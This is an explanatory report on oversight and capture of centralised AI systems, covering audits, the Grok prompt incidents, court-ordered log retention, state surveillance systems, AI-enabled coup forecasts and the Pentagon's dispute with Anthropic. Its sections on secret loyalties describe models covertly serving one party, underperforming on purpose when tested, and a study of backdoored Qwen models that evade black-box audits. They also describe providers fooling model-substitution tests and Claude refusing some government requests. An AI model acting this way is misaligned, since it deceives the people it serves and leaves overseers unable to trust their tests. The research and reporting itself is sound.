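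The law may cover more than these voluntary schemes do. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them, "deploying" a system could be interpreted to include using it internally. They recommend that companies restrict who can use their most advanced models, set up two bodies to oversee that use, and tell government agencies about the models' capabilities and safeguards. A government that received such reports would know more than the public, though it might have its own reasons not to disclose what it learned.

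### When an audit becomes a formality

A company can pass an audit without anyone becoming safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how this could happen even if everyone behaves rationally.

In one model, a vendor decides how auditable to make its AI system and how much to spend on preventing harm. Customers buy the system only if it meets a minimum standard of auditability. The vendor does no more than meet that standard, because more auditability costs money and makes penalties more likely. After buying, the customer decides how closely to monitor the system. If switching vendors would be expensive, evidence of harm gives the customer little bargaining power, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on prevention.

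Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor chooses to reduce that chance to 37%. With lower switching costs, it reduces the chance to 27%. If it also faces strong independent audits, it prevents the harm entirely.

The audits are the main reason the chance of harm falls to zero in this last case. Without monitoring by the customer, *e* in the example equals 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18, plus a number for exposure to independent audits. Any exposure above about 0.42 therefore brings *e* to at least 0.6 and the chance of harm to zero, however hard it is to switch vendors. Burnat and Davidson set the exposure at 1, which is more than enough. These figures illustrate how the parts of the model interact and do not measure any real market.

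The result depends on auditors whom the vendor cannot restrain. Embedded evaluators only partly meet this condition, because they need the company's agreement to enter and the company decides much of what they see. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient. METR withheld some unflattering claims from its report on the four companies because it judged them weak or marginal. That may have been good scientific practice, but outsiders can't check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

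METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that the evaluators' work so far has been more than a formality. NPR reports that METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. But none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release, so the evaluators' influence depends on whether the company, a regulator or the public acts on their findings.

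### Users and researchers on the outside

People with only black-box access can still test whether a service runs the model it names. A company that sells access to a well-known model could save money by running a smaller one instead, or by quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to use less memory.

One reply proves little, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. A researcher therefore has to compare many replies:

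1. Run a trusted copy of the model and collect several replies to each of a set of prompts.
2. Send the same prompts to the service and collect its replies.
3. Measure how similar the replies are within each collection and between the two.
4. Shuffle the replies between the collections many times and repeat the measurement, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
5. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, conclude that the service is running something else.

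Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten replies per prompt, it typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. When they tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Customers of those 11 were not getting quite the model Meta had published, but this doesn't prove that the services were cheating, since quantisation or different software settings could have the same effect.

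A provider that expects people to test which model it is running can make those tests much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting quantisation. They are also poor at detecting a substitute model if the provider uses it for only some requests, or recognises the test prompts and answers those with the real model. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the distribution of its replies differs from the real model's by only a tenth as much as if it sent every request there. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so a tester needs roughly 100 times as many. The probabilities that the model gives to each possible word would be stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

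More recently, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, often to people who can't buy it directly. It identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It examined three closely, and about 46% of its tests failed to confirm that the service was running the model it claimed.

All of these tests need a trustworthy reference to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a reference copy. For Claude or ChatGPT, only the company and its partners have the weights, so a researcher can compare a reseller with the official service but has nothing to check the official service against. Hardware attestation might eventually make that check possible. For now, outsiders can audit a central service best when its model is also available elsewhere. They couldn't learn what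 other users ask even from a perfect test.

### Tools for watching and tools for checking

Ansari's survey helps to explain why providers see so much more than outsiders. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable:** at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
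- **Near-term:** the technology exists but needs two or three years of further work.
- **Requires R&D:** important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- **Speculative:** only the idea exists.

Fifteen of the 20 methods receive the top rating, including all seven enforcement methods, such as output filters, rate limits and off-switches, and four of the six monitoring methods. Only four of the seven verification methods do, and these mostly rely on the provider's honesty. For instance, a provider can report the results of its own capability tests without independent proof. The other three, which would use hardware or cryptography to show an outsider how a particular answer was produced, are not ready. Users therefore still lack good ways to check on providers, even though providers can already watch and restrict them.

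The top rating also means only that the technology is in use, not that it would defeat a determined opponent. Ansari considers 12 kinds of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the organisation that deploys the model, the end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds on it. No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Whoever runs the servers can lie about which model is running or interfere with the evidence, and a state has more means than most to do so. This matters for military contracts, where the customer may be such a state.

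These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. In both disagreements, the second rater was one step more cautious about a mechanism that Ansari rates as deployable. Using the second rater's ratings would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from 15 to 13, which would hardly change the overall result, but seven mechanisms are too few to show how reliable the other ratings are.

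### Who gains from centralisation?

Central servers benefit AI companies, cloud companies and any government that can ask either of them for records, because all three can see how people use a model. If a company published the weights of its main model and everyone began to run their own copies, they would lose that view.

METR's team at Anthropic would lose much less, because the company would still have the training records, internal messages and unreleased models that the team is there to examine. Independent researchers would gain, because they could study the weights directly and use them as a reference copy to test any service that claimed to run the model.

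Centralisation makes it easier to audit how AI is used, but mainly for the provider and anyone it gives access to or has to obey. It makes the model itself harder for everyone else to audit. Whether the public benefits depends on what the provider does with the information it sees, and the public has few ways to find that out.

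## How have owners, states and attackers gained control over centralised systems?

People have gained control over centralised systems by owning them, working for the owner, winning a court order or breaking in. Only some of these cases are capture. A court order to keep records is lawful compulsion, which the company can contest in public. A government that uses its buying power to change a company's terms, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic, is applying pressure, and the company can still refuse. A coup carried out with AI is the most serious possibility, but it is still a forecast.

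### Owners and insiders

The system prompt is probably the easiest part of a chatbot to take over. Anyone with permission to edit it can change the answers every user gets, without retraining the model. This happened twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX). Grok also answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X.

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He thought the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompt, and he had a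 point, since they could quote the instruction instead of guessing at it from Grok's answers.

Early one Wednesday morning in May, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it gave a set response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, when users had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same response when she sent it a photograph from a dog show. Because chatbots normally vary their answers, she concluded from the repetition that someone had written this one in and had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

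According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had got around its review process. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

If xAI's account is right, an insider captured Grok in each incident, though briefly and fairly clumsily. Outsiders could see that Grok's behaviour had changed, but they had to rely on xAI's account of who made the changes and why. They could not tell whether an employee had acted alone or on orders.

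In July 2025, xAI itself changed Grok's prompt, telling the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right. Whether an owner's deliberate choice of slant counts as capture depends on whom a private company's chatbot should serve, but xAI was using the same power over the prompt that its employees had allegedly misused.

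Publishing the prompts let outsiders audit Grok's instructions, but the record had gaps. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks that same month, xAI blamed a prompt that encouraged the model to offend people who were politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text did not appear in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested that it publish them automatically whenever it deployed new ones.

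According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when Grok 4 was asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's view. Nobody reading the prompt would have found an instruction to do this. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

Other companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI had published system prompts for several versions of Grok, as well as text it inserts before requests from outside developers. It found nothing comparable for the leading models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its public chatbots. xAI's collection seems to contradict this, unless he thought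 it too incomplete to count.

A study from October 2026 suggests that a published prompt can leave out instructions a model receives. Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked models to choose candidates in nearly 500 American election races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time in tests through its developer interface, while OpenAI's GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time when it had to choose. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 tests without web access, and that the researchers found extra, hidden instructions in some requests. These may be the kind of inserted text that xAI had already published, or something new.

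A political lean in either direction could come from the training data or from the websites the model finds, so it does not prove that anyone put it there. But if Grok's choices depend so heavily on its searches, its owner could alter those choices by changing which sources the search returns, without changing the prompt.

### Courts

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall were likely to delete the evidence.

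The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and developers who used OpenAI's models without an agreement that nothing would be stored. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said it was storing the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

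OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the newspaper had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had itself proposed that sample size earlier in the case. It objected to the order because it wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Stein rejected the objection in January 2026.

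The order was lawful. The judges gave their reasons in public, OpenAI could appeal, and a protective order limited who could see the conversations. But one order to one company changed what happened to the records of hundreds of millions of people outside the lawsuit. Someone who deleted a conversation about a divorce in June 2025 would reasonably have expected it to disappear within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep it.

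A provider's deletion policy therefore protects users only as long as no court overrides it. Courts can demand the contents of a private laptop too, but they would have to find its owner first, and a single order could not cover everyone's laptop. The ChatGPT order also increased the amount of private material a thief could have taken from OpenAI.

### Intruders

Telephone networks provide the best test of whether intruders can exploit access meant for overseers. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required phone companies since 1994 to build networks that let the authorities tap calls with a court order. Critics long warned that others might use the same equipment.

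In autumn 2024, the American press reported that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers whom US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several large phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected American companies.

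Information about wiretaps is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it could reveal which of its agents the FBI has found. The hackers got this information from the overseer's records and could not have got it from ordinary call records. This supports the argument that a central point of oversight attracts attackers and makes a successful attack worse.

The phone companies might have been hacked even without wiretap equipment. Public evidence does not establish that the hackers got in through it, and they could have stolen call records from any company that kept them for billing. The companies also continued to run their networks and the authorities continued to use the wiretaps, so this was an intrusion rather than a complete takeover.

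An AI provider holds similar records that attackers could target. A hostile government that obtained the provider's list of accounts flagged for misuse would learn which of its own operations the provider had noticed. Stored conversations would reveal more than call records, which show who called whom but not what they said.

After the intrusion, CISA advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents the companies that carry messages from reading or auditing their contents. CISA had decided that, for these officials at least, protection from intruders mattered more than the companies' ability to inspect messages.

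### Systems run by states

A state that runs its own AI system can control it without hacking it or getting a court order. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that states run or police forces use, to find out which features help authoritarian practices. They expected the answer to depend on whether a country was a democracy.

| System | Place | Purpose |
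|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for police suspects in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for possible welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended people as military targets for Israel |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Combines surveillance data for policing |
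| Sfera | Moscow | Uses facial recognition in the metro |

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages, from idea to current state, including purchasing, design, testing and launch. They used procurement notices, technical audits, journalism, leaked screenshots and reports by human rights organisations, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that contributed to any of six authoritarian characteristics, including weaker accountability, information control, and safeguards that exist mostly for show.

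The paper describes such features in all six countries, in different combinations. In Moscow, a system introduced as a convenient way to pay for the metro also helped police find protesters. By 2022, according to reports cited in the paper, police had detained 141 people whom Sfera had identified. Some past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before they had done anything. This is the clearest case of capture among the six, because the authorities used a public service against its passengers.

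IJOP was a tool of repression from the start, so nobody had to capture it. It gathers medical, biometric, location and communications data about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but it selects people for detention using simple rules rather than a sophisticated model. A government can therefore do great harm with a central system without the newest AI, if it has enough data and nobody can refuse it.

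Human review did not always help. The Israeli military said that analysts checked Lavender's recommendations against international law and its own rules. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts often spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. The system had an error rate of about 10%.

Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if executive authorities control it and it draws on many sources of data. IJOP and Sfera fit this description best. Fewer institutions can veto what a centralised system does, and its operators may be exempt from the usual rules. Russian security agencies, for example, are exempt from limits on biometric data.

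Flock, the most fragmented of the six, has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers include shops and homeowners' associations. These customers own the data they collect but receive no legal or ethical training. Some share it informally with police, which has let federal agencies get around state laws. Police officers must enter a reason for each search, but investigations found many reasons too vague for an auditor to use. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. Responsibility is spread among the company, its customers and the police, so a regulator has no single organisation it could order to fix these problems.

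This suggests that dividing control is not enough to prevent abuse. It is weaker evidence about edge deployment, because the paper measures who controls a system and its data, not where the computation happens. Flock's customers are also connected in a network that lets police search far beyond their own town, while people who run separate models on their laptops are not.

Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six systems to end after an audit. Officials stopped it after tests showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and performed worse than the existing process. The city had built the system itself, tested it in a pilot and published the results. It also had the authority to shut it down, which nobody has over the whole Flock network. A central owner can therefore make an audit effective if it is willing to act on unfavourable findings.

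Sania and colleagues examined only six systems, too few to show how common these failures are, and chose them partly because public information about them was available. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later work. The study can show that both arrangements have failed, but not which fails more often.

### Coups with loyal AI

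Future AI systems could give one person much more power than any of these do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The forecast concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and it describes three risk factors.

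**Singular loyalty** means that AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. A ruler with such systems would no longer need soldiers or officials to cooperate, which is close to what Buterin feared. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. For example, an army in a hurry might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. The whole army would not have to be automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

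An AI system has a **secret loyalty** if it appears to serve its users or its country while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the leader of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. In 2025, arranging it would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might have noticed or objected. If AI takes over that work, a chief executive could have obedient systems build secretly loyal ones, which could then pass the loyalty on to their successors. A military might buy one of those successors years later and find nothing wrong when testing it.

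**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remained. Executives could demand unrestricted use of their company's best model while everyone else got a limited version. They could use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack into military systems.

These risks reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could be better at hiding a secret loyalty in a model than any auditor would be at finding it. A secretly loyal model could also perform badly on purpose when others tested it, so that they underestimated the abilities of whoever controlled it.

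Singular and secret loyalties lead to a coup only if governments and armies rely heavily on AI, which may not happen. Forethought also accepts that methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve and could keep up with methods for hiding them. It thinks a single central AI project would make the threat considerably worse, though the threat could arise without one. Its proposed remedies include dividing access among several parties.

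Exclusive access already exists in a milder form. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking computers than earlier models. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let these organisations secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

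On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public still could not use all its capabilities. For about two months, then, Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen had a hacking tool that their rivals and critics did not.

This exclusive access is not capture, and there was a good security reason for it, since releasing the model to everybody at once would have helped criminals as well as defenders. But any company or government with a dangerous model could give the same reason, whatever it privately intended to do with it. Exclusive access also gives more power when progress is faster. A two-month delay matters much more if models improve in that time as much as they now do in a year.

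### Audits for secret loyalties

Researchers can now test, on a small scale, whether an auditor could find a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) altered three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an older open-weight model, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. The altered models did this only in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met those conditions, they encouraged such actions about 70% of the time.

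Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with only black-box access. They used five techniques, from asking the model about its loyalties to starting a reply and letting the model finish it. They tested each technique with 30 replies at several levels of prior knowledge. The table gives the results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
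|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% with every technique |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% with every technique |
| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% with every technique |
| The politician whom the model favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The rates in the last row are per reply, and an auditor needs only one convincing reply to start an investigation. Asking directly about the right politician exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of replies, so 30 questions would probably be enough. The unaltered models never produced a false alarm in these tests. However, the auditor would already have to suspect the right politician.

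A technique that succeeded 5% of the time would still fail all 30 attempts in about a fifth of such tests, so zero out of 30 does not prove that a technique can never work. But all five techniques failed on all three models whenever the auditor did not know the politician's name, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Petri, a program that automatically holds many test conversations with a model, did no better without the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the circumstances, the smallest altered model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the unaltered version appeared to show it in 70%. Leading questions can evidently make an unaltered model appear loyal.

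An auditor can reduce this problem by asking the same questions about other politicians. With the middle-sized model and the five simpler techniques, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the right politician, and between 4% and 8% showed loyalty to each of four alternatives. In principle, an auditor could test every plausible politician in every plausible set of circumstances, but 100 politicians, 50 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination would require 100,000 conversations for a single model. The search would still fail if the real beneficiary was not on the list.

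Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying the conversations looked in random samples of 100 from the training data. When one in eight conversations helped create the loyalty, they made up five of the seven with the highest rating. When the share was only about one in 32, they made up one of the three with the highest rating. The rating model missed many others, but a single suspicious example could be enough to prompt a closer look.

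This gives evaluators with access to training data, such as Apollo Research at OpenAI, a considerable advantage over people who can only send queries. Inspecting a model's internals might also help, since earlier research found hidden behaviour that way, but Lamerton and Roger did not try it. They also note that a skilled attacker might disguise the training data.

The models were fairly small, and nobody knows how well the results apply to the largest ones. The loyalty was also unreliable outside conversations like those used to create it, so a better-funded attacker could probably do more damage. Still, a customer with only black-box access can take very little assurance from a model passing tests of this kind. Downloading the weights would not remove the loyalty, because the weights would contain it.

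### Cases that stay hidden

The known cases came to light in quite different ways.

| Case | Classification | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Capture by an insider, on xAI's account | Users read the new instruction |
| Grok, May 2025 | Capture by an insider, on xAI's account | Grok gave the same answer to unrelated questions |
| Grok, July 2025 | The owner's own decision; disputed whether it is capture | Users noticed the new instructions |
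| ChatGPT logs | Lawful compulsion | The court published its orders |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Pressure | The dispute went to court |
| Salt Typhoon | Intrusion into a system that did not use AI | Press reports and official statements |
| Sfera | Capture by the state | Protesters described their arrests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exclusive access, without capture | Anthropic announced it |
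| Coups with loyal AI | Forecast | It has not happened |

Several of these cases came to light because somebody was careless or open. If the May instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have mistaken the answers for Grok's usual opinions. If xAI had hidden its prompt in February, users would have had to infer from the answers that Grok was ignoring certain sources. A court can also seal its orders, which may prevent a company from telling its users that it is handing over their records.

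The list therefore probably overrepresents clumsy attempts relative to skilful ones. A clean audit does little to rule out a skilful attempt. If one model in 20 has a secret loyalty and an audit would detect one in ten of those, a model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of having one, down from 5%.

The known cases show that owners, insiders and states can turn central systems to their own ends, but not how often anyone has done so unnoticed. They are not evidence that hidden capture is common, and someone who assumes it behind every clean audit has a theory that cannot be disproved.

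## What did the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI show?

The Pentagon has bought AI from Anthropic and OpenAI under arrangements that left the two suppliers with very different amounts of control. Anthropic delivered a model that it could not monitor or change afterwards. OpenAI agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, with its own filters and staff in place. Both companies wanted to keep their models from being used in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI, whose arrangement gives the supplier more power to intervene, and blacklisted Anthropic.

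### From contract to court

In July 2025, the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department was already using Claude Gov under a usage policy that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not treated these bans as a security risk.

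That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department now wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

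On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

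Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. The next day, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but none followed. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. The government then removed that designation and allowed its staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was mostly for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The case was still open in mid-November, according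 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two architectures for one customer

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" in Claude Gov and could influence the model only before deployment.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement for classified work. OpenAI runs the safety stack and keeps "full discretion" over it. Engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI does not supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices. It says the arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

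| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Cloud platforms of Anthropic's partners | Cloud only |
| Who runs the filters | Anthropic runs none | OpenAI |
| What the company sees of use | Nothing directly | Enough to verify its red lines, according to OpenAI |
| How the company can change the system | It can offer a new model, which the department tests before installing | It can update its classifiers |
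| Permitted uses | The usage policy bans autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | "All lawful purposes", with some limits |

Both models run on cloud servers, so the difference is who controls the software around the model and who can see how it is used.

OpenAI's classifiers can inspect requests and replies, but they may not reveal what a request is for. An analyst who asks a model to match names with addresses could be working on a payroll or on surveillance. Cleared staff might know the context, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which records they can read or whom they could tell about a problem. In an internal memo that the news site The Information said it had obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business, but he may still be right.

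The published contract is also weaker than OpenAI's red lines. One red line bars any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The contract cites the January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the phrase about human control has no date.

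On 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition to its agreement with the Pentagon that bans intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which a ban on intentional surveillance would not cover.

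### The "operational veto"

Michael set out the government's objection in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military by adding restrictions that went beyond the law. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war.

He later gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

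The objection has some merit even if Anthropic's intentions were good. An officer with two minutes to act cannot wait for a company to approve an exception, and a commander who is unsure whether a tool will work may have to plan without it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

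A contractual ban, however, gives a company little power to prevent a use if it cannot see when the customer breaks the ban. The government therefore needed to show that Anthropic also had some technical control, and its account of that control changed. On 17 March, Michael told the California court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that live access was not the department's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

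The table separates what each side claimed from what the courts found.

| Question | Government's claim | Anthropic's claim | Court findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic alter or disable a deployed model? | Yes, at first; later, that this was not its main concern | No | California: undisputed that it cannot |
| Might it supply a sabotaged update? | Yes | It has no motive, and the department tests every model | California: many suppliers could do this, and there is no basis for expecting it of Anthropic |
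| Did it seek a role in approving operations? | Yes, in the December meeting | No, and it offered to rule this out in the contract | California: no evidence that it sought more than its usage policy |
| Have built-in restrictions blocked government work? | Yes | The model refused some requests from a health agency, which was using the commercial version | D.C. Circuit: yes, more than once; California: the refusals at the health agency were not malicious |

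Poisoned updates are a more serious worry than a kill switch. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, but Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that such tests could miss a hidden loyalty. The same is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI. OpenAI's arrangement carries an extra risk, because OpenAI can also change the filters while the system is in use.

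After the government conceded this, its case in California depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. The company sensibly replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract and done the damage later.

### Two courts, two answers

The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this covers hidden attacks, not a company that argues openly over contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

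Lin also faulted the procedure. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Nothing in the record showed that the department had considered milder measures, such as ending the contract. She left the department free to buy its AI from somebody else.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a 2018 law with broader wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing such a risk. He gave three reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a current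 military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

The difference in wording explains only some of the disagreement, because the two courts also differed on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that the department had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Katsas also thought that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards made the process fair enough.

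Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", as Courthouse News reported, and had pointed out that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile nations and other bad actors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that her dissent argued Anthropic did meet the definition, but its summary almost certainly omits the word "not".

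Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

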